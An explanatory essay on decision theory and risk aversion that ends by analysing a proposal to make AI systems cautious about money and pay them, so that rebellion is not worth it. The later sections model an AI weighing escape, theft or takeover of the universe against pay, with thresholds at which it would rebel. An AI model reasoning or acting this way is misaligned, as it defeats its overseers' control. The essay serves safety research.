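# Can an expected utility agent be specified to be safely and coherently cautious?

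## What a cautious agent is, and four test cases

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a piece of software) should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. Under the orthodox version, expected utility theory, the agent should give each possible outcome a number for how good it is, average those numbers for each option, weighted by probability, and pick the option with the highest average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule its classic foundation in 1944. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), it remains the standard approach in economics and policy analysis for both mundane and catastrophic risks.

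Most people turn down some bets that would pay off on average, and theorists have proposed several ways to build that reluctance into a formal agent. This work now has a practical use, because some researchers want to train AI systems to be cautious. But it is far from obvious that any single method gives good answers both for a $100 bet and for a bet with civilisation at stake, and also avoids bad outcomes when the agent makes a series of choices.

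### Gambles and what they are worth

A gamble is an option whose outcome is uncertain, and it can be described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an average payoff of $50. Suppose that an agent starts with no money and that its utility for any sum is the square root of that sum, so u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 10. The flip's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, or ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so $25 is the agent's certainty equivalent for the flip, the sure amount that it finds exactly as good as the gamble.

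An agent is risk-averse if it values a gamble at less than the gamble's average payoff. This agent values the flip at $25, though the average payoff is $50. It would take a sure $40 over the flip, because the $40 gives it a utility of 6.3 and the flip an expected utility of 5. A risk-neutral agent, whose utility rises with money in a straight line, has a certainty equivalent of $50 and would take the flip. The square root is a concave utility function, which means each additional unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Here, the first $25 adds as much utility as the next $75.

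Doubling every utility and adding seven doesn't change the agent's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm it is. Utilities also don't measure effort or enthusiasm, a point made in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the research organisation Forethought for AI systems that are cautious about resources such as money and computing power. Suppose the step from $10 to $11 adds more utility than the step from $1,000 to $1,001. This implies only that the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. We can't infer how hard it will work for the extra dollar.

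### The four axioms

Why average the utilities, rather than look at the worst one or the most likely one? Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences between gambles and laid down four conditions on them:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles. It prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C.
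- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never reverses the preference between them.

When C is death, an agent that satisfies continuity will accept some chance of dying in exchange for $10, provided the chance is small enough. Many people say they would refuse any such trade, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that these same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Some defenders of the precautionary principle still reject the axiom. For instance, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches (2021) model precaution with a ranking that puts avoiding catastrophe before everything else.

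Caution conflicts more often with the Independence axiom of expected utility theory. The idea behind the axiom is that an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any component they share. A cautious agent may reply that it cares about features of the whole gamble, such as whether there is a guaranteed minimum, and that comparing gambles piece by piece misses these features.

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is some utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. The agent need not calculate anything to satisfy the axioms, as long as it chooses as if it did. The theorem puts no limit on what the agent wants, so the utility function could be foolish or monstrous. Nor does the theorem give a reason to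 obey the axioms. Someone who doubts that rational agents must average utilities can doubt the independence axiom instead. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011), whose paper the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative theories of rational choice* (2017) cites, go further and argue that theorems of this kind cannot justify the rule that we should act as expected utility maximisers.

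The set-up also assumes that the probabilities of the gambles are known. This is true of a roulette wheel, but not of a mountaineer's decision whether to try for a summit. She may have weather statistics, but she has to judge how far to trust them and whether they apply to that day. Economists have distinguished the two situations since Frank Knight's work of 1921. They usually call the first risk, and many now call the second, in which the probabilities themselves are unknown, ambiguity. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the theorem to ambiguous cases by showing that an agent that satisfies his axioms acts as if it had one definite probability for every event. Ambiguity therefore makes no difference to such an agent, which treats a 50% that is pure guesswork exactly like the 50% of a fair coin. Many cautious people would object to treating the two alike.

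### Where caution can enter

An agent that maximises expected utility can be cautious only through the shape of its utility function. If it is risk-averse about money, its utility for money must be concave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses two coffee drinkers to show why this is odd. One cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last, but is very reluctant to give up a guaranteed one. Both would rather have one cup than flip a coin for two cups or none. Expected utility theorists have to assign both drinkers the same concave utility function, though only the first drinker gets less out of a second cup.

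*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares three bets, each with an expected value of 4.5. The first is a coin flip to win 10 or lose 1. The second is a coin flip to win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001. The third is a lottery in which one ball in a million pays about 5.5 million and every other ball costs 1. Almost nobody would regard these bets as interchangeable, and the paper uses cases like this to argue that expected utility maximisation prohibits sensitivity to risk. That claim is too strong, as the paper concedes in a footnote. If the payoffs are in dollars, an agent with a concave utility function can value the three bets differently. The agent must be indifferent only if the payoffs are already utilities. An expected utility maximiser can therefore be as cautious as it likes about money, but it cannot also be cautious about utility.

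Those who find this too restrictive have proposed three kinds of alternative to expected utility. Some have the agent give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Others give the agent many probability estimates instead of one and have it plan for the least favourable. A third group has the agent score each option only by its worst outcomes, for example by the average of the worst 5%.

### Cautious about what?

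What an agent is cautious about matters as much as how its caution is specified. The simplest option is caution about the agent's own resources, which is what Forethought has in mind. An agent can be cautious in this way and still be bold about other things. For example, hedge fund traders are mostly risk-averse about their own wealth, but their employers design salaries and bonuses to make them nearly risk-neutral with the fund's money.

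An agent may instead be cautious about the state of the world, such as how many people live well, regardless of who brings that about. Caution about resources can also make an agent cautious about the world. Forethought considers an AI that cares only about human welfare and can turn resources into welfare at a constant rate. If it is risk-averse about resources, it must be risk-averse about welfare too. It might then refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly, because obeying would also very slightly raise the chance of a hellish future.

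An agent can also be cautious about the difference it makes, which *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines as how much better the outcome is if the agent acts than if it does nothing. This kind of caution can favour a different choice from caution about the state of the world. Suppose a storm will hit either the north coast or the south coast, with equal probability, and a relief agency has one boat, moored in the north. If the agency leaves it there, 10 people survive a northern storm and nobody survives a southern one. If it moves the boat, nobody survives a northern storm and 11 people survive a southern one. Anyone who cares about the number of survivors, however cautiously, should move the boat, because an even chance of 11 or none is better than an even chance of 10 or none. But compared with doing nothing, moving the boat brings an even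 chance of 10 extra deaths or 11 extra survivors, so an agency that is cautious about its own difference may leave the boat where it is.

The agency has then violated stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Greaves and colleagues prove that risk aversion about one's own difference leads to such violations. They conclude that these preferences cannot express pure benevolence, but they do not call them immoral. Greaves said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that, as a result, people who want to be sure of making a difference should avoid work on preventing human extinction, since the chance that one person's contribution determines the outcome is minuscule. Someone who is cautious about the fate of the world does not have that reason to avoid the work.

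### Safe and coherent

A cautious agent should meet two separate demands, safety and coherence. A safe agent makes sensible choices at both everyday and catastrophic stakes. A coherent agent never accepts a series of trades that guarantees a loss, never reverses its own plans, and never pays to avoid free information.

Coherence is a more precise standard than safety, and expected utility maximisers do well on it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent will always look at free evidence that may bear on its decision, as long as it updates its probabilities in the standard way. In the 1970s and 1980s, Peter Hammond showed that only an expected utility maximiser can count on following through with whatever plan looked best at the outset. Both results have critics. Hammond's proof assumes an agent that predicts its own later choices and plans around them, and some defenders of rival theories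 reject that assumption. Lara Buchak, who developed one of those theories, defends paying to avoid evidence in some circumstances.

Safety is more a matter of judgement than coherence is, and a coherent agent is not necessarily safe. Forethought describes an agent that would take a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of owning the universe. Its designers grant that this preference seems unwise, but the agent satisfies all four axioms.

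### Four test cases

Between them, four choices cover the range of stakes and both demands.

1. The everyday bet: a 50% chance of losing $100 and a 50% chance of gaining $110.
2. The long shot: a 51% chance of a modest payment x, against a 50% chance of an enormous prize W. In either option the alternative is nothing.
3. The small chance of disaster: an almost certain gain g, with a one-in-a-million chance of a loss L.
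4. The staged choice: a gamble that resolves in two steps, at which the agent may change its mind or receive an offer of information. For example, one coin decides whether the game goes on at all. If it does, the agent chooses between $40 and a second coin flip for $100, and someone may offer to reveal the second coin first.

An agent can reasonably decline the everyday bet once, but there is a problem if it would decline the bet however rich it was. The economist Matthew Rabin made this problem precise in 2000. When there is a small chance of disaster, an agent can make two opposite mistakes. It can ignore L because the probability is tiny, or it can refuse any gain that carries some chance of L, which would rule out even crossing a street.

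The risk-neutral agent is a useful baseline. It accepts the everyday bet, whose average payoff is ½ × 110 − ½ × 100 = $5. In the disaster case, it accepts whenever 0.999999 × g exceeds 0.000001 × L, which means L must be less than 999,999 times g. For a gain of $10, the cut-off is just under $10 million. This policy is moderate, but it gives no extra weight to ruin. An agent with $1 million will risk all of it to gain $10 at these odds, and will value the opportunity at about $9. If the agent is risk-neutral in human lives, it treats a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths as exactly as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. Some people will find that proportionate, while others will think the end of humanity is worse than the number of deaths alone implies.

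The risk-neutral agent handles the staged choice without difficulty, because it maximises expected utility with a linear utility function. It is considered dangerous because of how it handles the long shot. It accepts the payment x only if 0.51 × x exceeds 0.50 × W, so x must be more than 98% of the prize W. If the prize is a trillion dollars, the agent rejects any offer below about $980 billion. Longer odds hardly help, because it still prefers a one-in-a-thousand chance of the trillion to any sure payment under $1 billion.

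Forethought describes an AI that has ended up with a goal its developers never intended, such as making paperclips, and that can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate. The AI believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. Even if it trusted its developers completely, they would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to keep it cooperative. That would leave humanity with less than half, and could leave the AI well placed to seize the rest. The AI might also not believe the offer, in which case rebelling would still be its best option.

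## Concave utility and the calibration theorem

An expected utility maximiser is cautious about money if its marginal utility, the utility that one more dollar adds, falls as its wealth grows. Suppose the square-root agent has $1,000 and someone offers it a coin flip to win or lose $500. A win would raise its utility by 7.1, from 31.6 to 38.7, while a loss would lower it by 9.3, to 22.4. The agent declines, even though it would lose no money on average. Any agent with steadily falling marginal utility will decline a fair bet, because the dollars it could lose are worth more to it than the dollars it could win.

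Whether the agent takes a bet that is slightly better than fair depends on how sharply its utility function bends. If the function bends sharply enough to make the agent refuse such a $100 bet, it also has drastic effects on the agent's choices at larger stakes.

### The Arrow–Pratt coefficient

Economists measure the bend with a coefficient that John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow introduced in the 1960s:

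A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

Here u′(w) is marginal utility at wealth w, and u″(w) is the rate at which marginal utility changes, which is negative for a risk-averse agent. Dividing by u′(w) removes the arbitrary unit of utility, since doubling every utility doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The coefficient A is the proportion by which marginal utility falls with each extra dollar. If A is 0.001, one more dollar reduces marginal utility by 0.1%.

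The coefficient gives a quick estimate of an agent's risk premium, the gap between a gamble's average payoff and its certainty equivalent. Take a small gamble X with an average of zero and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of σ². Near w, the utility function is roughly a parabola, so u(w + X) ≈ u(w) + u′(w)X + ½u″(w)X². When we average over the outcomes, the middle term vanishes and leaves u(w) + ½u″(w)σ². Paying a sure amount π instead would leave the agent with about u(w) − πu′(w). Setting the two equal gives

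π ≈ ½ × A(w) × σ²

In the everyday bet, the $100 loss and the $110 gain are each $105 from the $5 average, so the variance is 11,025. For the square-root agent, A(w) is 1/(2w). If it has $100,000, its risk premium is about 3 cents, and it values the bet at $4.97. It would refuse the bet only if its total wealth were below $551.25.

Other smooth utility functions share the square root's near-neutrality over small stakes. Halving the stakes of a bet halves its average payoff but quarters its variance, so the risk premium shrinks faster than the expected gain. Arrow and Pratt showed that an agent with any smooth utility function will accept a small enough version of any favourable bet. To refuse the everyday bet, an agent needs a coefficient of about 0.0009, which means that its marginal utility falls by 0.09% with each dollar it gains. If the coefficient stays at that level while the agent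 gains $10,000, the next dollar is worth less than one eight-thousandth of what a dollar was worth at the start.

### Deriving Rabin's theorem

Matthew Rabin's 2000 calibration theorem shows that this compounding doesn't depend on a particular formula for utility. In *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Cox and Sadiraj give a short proof using the same everyday bet.

Suppose that an agent with a concave utility function refuses the bet at every wealth level above $100. At any such level w, the gain can't be worth more than the loss:

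u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

Marginal utility falls as wealth rises, so each of the $110 gained is worth at least u′(w + 110), and each of the $100 lost is worth at most u′(w − 100). Therefore 110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100). The two wealth levels in this inequality are $210 apart, so marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of its former value whenever wealth rises by $210.

The agent also refuses the bet when it is $210 richer, $420 richer, and so on, so the factor of 10/11 applies each time. The first $210 of any gain adds at most 210 × u′(w) to utility, the next $210 adds at most 10/11 of that, and the one after adds at most (10/11)² of it. The series 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … never exceeds 11. So no gain, however large, can add more than 11 × 210 × u′(w), which is what $2,310 would add if every dollar were worth u′(w).

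Losing the first $210 lowers utility by at least 210 × u′(w), and each further $210 loss lowers it by at least 1.1 times as much as the one before. Eight such losses, $1,680 in total, lower utility by at least 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷ ≈ 11.4 times 210 × u′(w). Gains can raise it by at most 11 times that amount, so the agent must turn down a coin flip that would cost it $1,680 on tails and pay it a trillion dollars on heads.

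Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022) show in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited* that the true threshold is lower still. They compare the utility of whole blocks of wealth instead of the slopes at two points, and find that the factor of 10/11 applies over every $110. The agent therefore refuses any even-odds bet with a loss of $880, however large the gain. If it also refuses to risk $100 for $125, it refuses any such bet with a loss of $400.

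### What the argument assumes

The derivation relies on three premises:

- Final wealth: the agent assigns utility to its total wealth after the bet, and doesn't treat a gain or loss as something separate.
- Range: the agent refuses the bet at every wealth level, or at least over a wide range of them.
- Concavity: no dollar adds more utility than the one before it. Without this premise, utility could climb steeply again at some high level of wealth, and a large enough prize could make up for the loss.

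A single refusal shows very little about how an agent will choose at high stakes. An agent might value each dollar below $50,000 at 1.2 units of utility and each dollar above it at 1. With exactly $50,000, it refuses the everyday bet, because losing $100 would lower its utility by 120 and winning $110 would raise it by only 110. With $50,200, it accepts, because even a loss would leave it above the threshold. Its utility function is concave, and its choices at high stakes are unremarkable.

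But a finite range of wealth is enough. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) recounts Rabin's example of an agent that refuses the everyday bet only while its wealth is below $300,000. If it has less than $290,000, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million. Balter and colleagues' method raises the $12 million to over $23 million. The table gives some of Balter and colleagues' figures for an agent that refuses the everyday bet. In the right-hand column, the agent has $290,000.

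| Possible loss | Gain it must refuse, if it refuses the everyday bet at every wealth level | Gain it must refuse, if it refuses the everyday bet up to $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $601 | $601 |
| $800 | $6,716 | $6,716 |
| $1,000 | any amount | $2.4 million |
| $2,000 | any amount | $23.5 million |
| $4,000 | any amount | $192 million |

The figures in the right-hand column are so large because 90 blocks of $110 fit between $290,000 and $300,000. At $300,000, an extra dollar is worth less than one five-thousandth of what it was worth at $290,000, and because utility is concave, its value can't rise again at higher wealth. Even an agent that refuses the everyday bet only at its present wealth and at every level up to $20,000 higher must refuse to risk $1,211 for $1 million.

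Cox and Sadiraj cite work that disputes whether people refuse small bets over such a range of wealth. But Mu and colleagues cite a survey of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth exceeded $10 million, in which 71% said they would refuse a hypothetical coin flip to win $550 or lose $500. So at least some very rich people seem to refuse small bets, though answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what they would do with real money.

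### Does the theorem refute expected utility?

Rabin and Richard Thaler concluded from the theorem that expected utility theory is implausible as an account of how people choose. Cox and Sadiraj object that the theorem refutes only one version of the theory. The axioms concern gambles over prizes but don't specify whether a prize is a level of final wealth or a change in wealth, so someone can satisfy every axiom while assigning utility to changes.

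Cox and Sadiraj construct such an agent. Its utility is linear for losses and for gains below $1, at 0.9 per dollar, and a larger gain of y dollars has a utility of y to the power 0.9. It refuses to risk $100 for less than about $149, so it turns down the everyday bet however rich it is. Yet it will risk $1,680 for $3,412, and $20,000 for $53,470. These choices are fairly cautious but not absurd. Rubinstein's *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006) makes the same point about the axioms.

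This objection succeeds as a defence of the axioms, but it is less helpful to someone designing an agent. An agent that assigns utility to changes can choose differently between the same final outcomes when they are described differently. In Rubinstein's example, a person with wealth w turns down a coin flip to lose $10 or win $11. If he instead started with nothing and had to choose between a sure sum w and an even chance of w − 10 or w + 11, he might well take the gamble, although the possible final wealth levels are the same in both cases.

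Such an agent can also give up money for no benefit. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a sure $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000 and, at the same time, between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair of choices gives a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in both cases, but only 3% of people picked it.

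Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker proved in 2009 that any agent that evaluates its bets one at a time can be led into a dominated combination like this one, unless its risk aversion takes one special form, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Cox and Sadiraj's agent lacks that form, and they acknowledge that their paper leaves open whether such agents are vulnerable to money pumps. A designer who wants coherence therefore has a strong reason to make the agent care about final wealth, and then Rabin's theorem applies in full.

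Cox and Sadiraj also argue that the problem affects rival theories. Similar reasoning from a different pattern of small refusals leads to absurd results in prospect theory, and *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?* (Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, 2013) extends the challenge to further theories.

### When the probabilities are the agent's own

Rabin's theorem assumes that the agent believes the coin is fair. *Calibrating the Subjective* (Whitmeyer, 2025) shows that the extreme implications disappear if an observer sees the agent refuse a bet but doesn't know what probability it assigns to winning. Suppose the agent refuses to risk $100 for $110 on some event, over any range of wealth levels. Then the only other bets on that event that it must refuse are those that risk at least as much and offer no better a ratio of gain to loss. For example, it must refuse to risk $2,000 for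 $2,200, but it may accept risking $2,000 for $12 million.

Pessimism can explain the refusal as well as a concave utility function can. A risk-neutral agent that believes it has a 45% chance of winning expects to lose $5.50 on the everyday bet, so it refuses the bet at every level of wealth. At the same odds, it would accept the chance to win $12 million.

Whitmeyer argues that an agent told by a laboratory that a coin is fair need not believe it. Further bets may not reveal the agent's beliefs either, because its utility for money could depend on which event occurs. Whitmeyer's result weakens inferences from an agent's choices to its utility function, but it does not help a designer who has chosen both the utility function and the probabilities. It matters more for trained AI systems, whose developers can only infer how cautious they are from their choices. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026)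 shows that predictions from small-stakes choices can also be wrong when an agent's choices are partly random.

### Choosing a curve for a machine

Rubinstein doubts that any set of assumptions avoids absurd conclusions far from the setting they were made for. He shows that a few plausible assumptions about impatience imply that a man would give up an apple a day for life, starting on day 18, in return for one apple now. An economist can use a model only where it works, but a designer who gives an agent a single utility function can't limit it in this way, because the agent will apply it to every choice it faces.

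However, the economists Rabin criticised were trying to explain why people refuse small bets, whereas a designer can build an agent that accepts them. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, argue that people should accept them too, and be nearly risk-neutral unless the stakes are huge. Their main reason is that many small, independent risks tend to cancel out. They think the case is even stronger for organisations. They still recommend insurance against losses that would change someone's life.

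Mu and colleagues go further and show that refusing small favourable bets can be a mistake. Most agents face background risk, which is uncertainty about their wealth that is unrelated to the bet on offer. Suppose an agent's wealth could end up anywhere across a range of many thousands of dollars, and the probability hardly varies from one $210 stretch to the next. Taking the everyday bet moves half the probability up by $110 and the other half down by $100. This raises the chance of finishing above any given level of wealth, so any agent that prefers more money to less should accept. For two common bell-like distributions with fairly thick tails, background risk with a standard deviation of about $2,000 is enough for this result, while the value of $100,000 in a stock index fund has a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year.

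So far, near-neutrality over small bets seems desirable in a machine, but current experiments aim for much more caution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes training AI systems towards an Arrow–Pratt coefficient of 0.01 at every wealth level, and calls for a degree of risk aversion that "continues to make sensible choices" as the stakes change. Its target agent values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, which seems reasonable. But the same agent would pay $42 to avoid the everyday bet, and would refuse to risk $70 at even odds however large the prize.

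With a smaller coefficient, the same problem appears at higher stakes. Forethought also considers a coefficient of 0.000001, which makes an agent roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001. This agent values the everyday bet at half a cent below its $5 average. Yet it refuses the same bet with every sum multiplied by 10,000, an even chance of losing $1 million or gaining $1.1 million. Rabin and Bazerman use this gamble as an example of a project that a $2 billion business should accept. The refusal may do no harm if the agent is cautious only about its own money, but an agent that was equally cautious with the firm's money would manage it poorly.

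A designer could instead choose a curve whose coefficient falls as wealth rises. The square-root agent does well on smaller bets. With $1 million, it accepts the everyday bet, and it will risk half its fortune at even odds for a gain of about $672,000. But it does badly on the long shot, the choice between a 51% chance of a payment x and a 50% chance of an enormous prize W. It chooses the chance at W unless x is at least 96% of W, only slightly below the 98% that a risk-neutral agent requires.

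These two failures are linked. Suppose having nothing has zero utility. If an agent prefers a 51% chance of x to a 50% chance of W, the utility of x must be at least 50/51 of the utility of W. So once the agent owns x, it will refuse any gamble for W that carries more than a 1-in-51 chance of losing everything. If this holds for every W, no prize is large enough to make it accept such a gamble. That policy is sensible for an agent with $4 million but ridiculous for one with $394. Rabin's theorem therefore limits what a single utility curve can do, but it doesn't show that concave utility fails. The designer has to choose the level of wealth at which further gains should almost stop mattering, and accept how the agent will behave once it gets there.

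## Constant absolute risk aversion as a design for AI

A June 2026 Forethought proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill would set that level of wealth very low. They recommend that AI companies train their systems so that money and computing power quickly stop adding much utility, whatever other goals the systems develop. Companies would also pay the systems for their work. An AI with the wrong goals would then have little to gain from taking over the world, and it would lose its pay if it tried and failed. Thornley and MacAskill offer this as an extra defence, alongside efforts to give AI systems good goals.

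The idea is older than their proposal, which refers readers to a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman for more detail. In a talk titled *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon presented joint work with Shulman, most of it his. She imagined an AI deciding whether to escape human control. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that humans will catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it receives a reward, so it will cooperate if the reward gives it more than 80% of the utility of taking over the universe.

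Whether a small reward can be worth that much depends on the AI's goals. Suppose it wants to make copies of some genome, up to a maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make them all, it prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. It prefers the gamble if the copies would fill the universe. Salamon also pointed out that people might break their promise to the AI, and that no trade is possible if the AI thinks it is more likely to escape than people are to keep their promise.

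### The formula and its properties

Thornley and MacAskill add a specific utility function, which makes it possible to calculate how much the AI would need:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α is a positive number that sets how cautious it is. As wealth grows from zero, exp(−αw) shrinks from 1 towards zero, so utility rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it. If α is 0.01, utility is about 0.5 at a wealth of $69 and about 0.993 at $500.

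Marginal utility is α × exp(−αw), which falls by the same proportion with each extra dollar. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient therefore equals α at every level of wealth, which is why economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. If a CARA agent with wealth w takes a gamble with payoff X, its expected utility is

1 − exp(−αw) × E[exp(−αX)]

where E means the probability-weighted average. Wealth only multiplies the last term by a constant, so it can't change which gamble comes out best. The gamble's certainty equivalent is −(1/α) × ln E[exp(−αX)], with no w in it. With an α of 0.01, a coin flip for $100 is worth the same $38 to a penniless agent and to a billionaire.

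Background risk cancels in the same way. If the agent's wealth also depends on an independent gamble Y, the average splits into E[exp(−αX)] × E[exp(−αY)]. The second factor is the same for every option, so Y doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. According to Forethought, only CARA and risk-neutral agents have this property.

The exception is when huge losses are likely enough to make E[exp(−αY)] infinite. Every option then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the formula can't rank them. A CARA agent that would normally refuse the everyday bet has this problem when it faces the thick-tailed background risks that Mu and colleagues describe. Accepting the bet would raise its chance of finishing above any given level of wealth, but the formula doesn't rank accepting above refusing.

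### The price of cooperation

In Forethought's main example, the long shot is an AI's rebellion. The AI estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning the enormous prize W if it rebels, and that there is a 51% chance humans will keep a promise to pay it x if it cooperates.

Since W is enormous, its utility is almost exactly 1, and rebellion has an expected utility of 0.50. With an α of 0.01, the AI cooperates if

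0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.50

Rearranging gives exp(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. Forethought rounds this up to $394. The size of the prize barely changes this amount. If a successful rebellion brought the AI only $1,000, it would still need $392.95 to cooperate, 23 cents less than if rebellion could bring it the whole universe.

If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has a present value of $394. For an AI that produces 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, that wage is around 0.1% of what leading companies charged for the same output from their best models in 2026.

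A much less cautious AI costs more. If α is 0.000001, the payment must exceed 1,000,000 × ln 51, or about $3.93 million, which means a wage of roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought argues that this could still be affordable, because a day's work from a superintelligent system would be worth far more. But a company may run many copies of one AI, and each copy may care only about its own pay, so Forethought recommends paying every copy. Paying a million copies would cost about $100,000 a day at the higher α and $1 billion a day at the lower one.

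More generally, let p be the probability that the AI assigns to receiving its pay if it cooperates, and q the probability that it assigns to winning if it rebels. For an arbitrarily large prize, the payment must exceed

(1/α) × ln( p / (p − q) )

With α at 0.01 and q at 50%, an AI that is 90% sure it will be paid will cooperate for $81, while one that is 50.1% sure needs $622. An AI company can win over a less cautious AI by paying more, but no payment is enough if the AI trusts the company so little that p is no higher than q.

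### How cautious is too cautious?

A higher α makes cooperation cheaper, but it also makes small, safe crimes more attractive. Forethought gives the example of an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. If α is high, $394 is practically as good as unlimited wealth, so cooperation has an expected utility of about 0.51. The AI steals if

0.99 × (1 − exp(−10α)) > 0.51

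which is true when α is above about 0.072. An AI with an α of 0.01 cooperates comfortably, since the theft has an expected utility of only 0.09.

But the same AI would steal $100 if it had a 99% chance of success, because it prefers a 99% chance of anything above about $70 to a 51% chance of $394. Higher pay would barely help, because the AI would still prefer a 99% chance of $73 to a 51% chance of unlimited wealth. The company would have to make its promise of payment more credible. If the AI were 99% sure of being paid, it would choose whichever sum was larger.

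However, a CARA agent refuses the everyday bet, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, only if α exceeds about 0.0009, the point above which ½ × exp(100α) + ½ × exp(−110α) is more than 1. As the prize in an even-odds bet grows, its term shrinks towards zero, so the agent refuses the bet whatever the prize if ½ × exp(αL) is at least 1, where L is the possible loss. This is true once L reaches (ln 2)/α. An agent just cautious enough to refuse the everyday bet will therefore refuse an even chance of losing $763, whatever it could win.

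| α | Payment needed in the long shot | Loss it will never risk at even odds | Everyday bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | $56 | $10 | refuses |
| 0.01 | $393 | $69 | refuses |
| 0.0009 | about $4,300 | about $763 | roughly indifferent |
| 0.000001 | $3.93 million | $693,000 | accepts |

The payment is always about 5.7 times the loss limit, so a designer can't lower one without lowering the other. Still, with α slightly below 0.0009, the AI behaves reasonably in both test cases. It accepts the everyday bet, and its cooperation costs about $1.20 a day. It would refuse to risk $800 on a coin flip for a fortune, but this matters little if it is cautious only about its own money.

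### Why not constant relative risk aversion?

The obvious alternative is constant relative risk aversion, under which an agent's attitude to a bet depends on the share of its wealth at stake. The utility function is w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln w if γ is 1, and the Arrow–Pratt coefficient is γ/w, which falls as the agent gets richer. The square-root agent is the case where γ is ½. Constant relative risk aversion describes people more realistically than CARA does. Forethought concedes that CARA is a bad model of human preferences, but still prefers it as a target for AI, for several reasons.

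CARA utility has a ceiling, but constant relative risk aversion utility has none if γ is 1 or less, so for any payment there is some prize large enough to make the AI rebel. Suppose an AI with logarithmic utility has $1,000 that it keeps whatever happens, and rebelling gives it a 50% chance of gaining a trillion dollars. To cooperate, it would need a 51% chance of about $666 billion.

This argument doesn't apply if γ is above 1, because utility then has a ceiling too. But the price of cooperation rises with the AI's wealth. When γ is 2, the payment in the long shot must be 50 times the AI's wealth, or $50,000 for an AI with $1,000 and $50 million for an AI with $1 million. A CARA agent with an α of 0.01 needs $393 in both cases. It is also very reluctant to invest in risky assets at any level of wealth, so it would struggle to gain control by building up a fortune.

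Under relative risk aversion, trainers also need to know how wealthy the AI thinks it is in order to reward the right choice. This belief depends on what the AI expects to earn later and whether it counts money that belongs to its copies. Under CARA, the right choice between two gambles doesn't depend on wealth, so trainers can calculate it from the gambles alone. Forethought adds that CARA is less vulnerable to arguments about repeated gambles.

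### Confident AIs and rival bidders

The payment formula implies that an AI will rebel if it is sure enough of winning. Thornley calculates that an AI with an α of 0.01 and a guaranteed salary with a present value of $800 would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. But if it were only 80% sure of being paid, no salary could deter it from rebelling when its chance of success was above 80%.

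Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs may be this confident, but hopes its proposal will work on the weaker systems that come before them. A weaker system has to consider that an apparent chance to take over may be a test. Its developers could pay it to help align its more powerful successors. In a comment on the online forum LessWrong, Alex Mallen called the proposal a potentially good backup plan if misalignment seems very likely, the AIs have less than about an 80% chance of taking over, and developers can't pause.

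Trust is hard to establish when developers control almost everything an AI sees and many users make it fake offers. Forethought suggests starting by actually paying, then building a public record. A company could also set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. Small sums help because an AI has little reason to suspect that a company will break a promise that costs it 10 cents a day.

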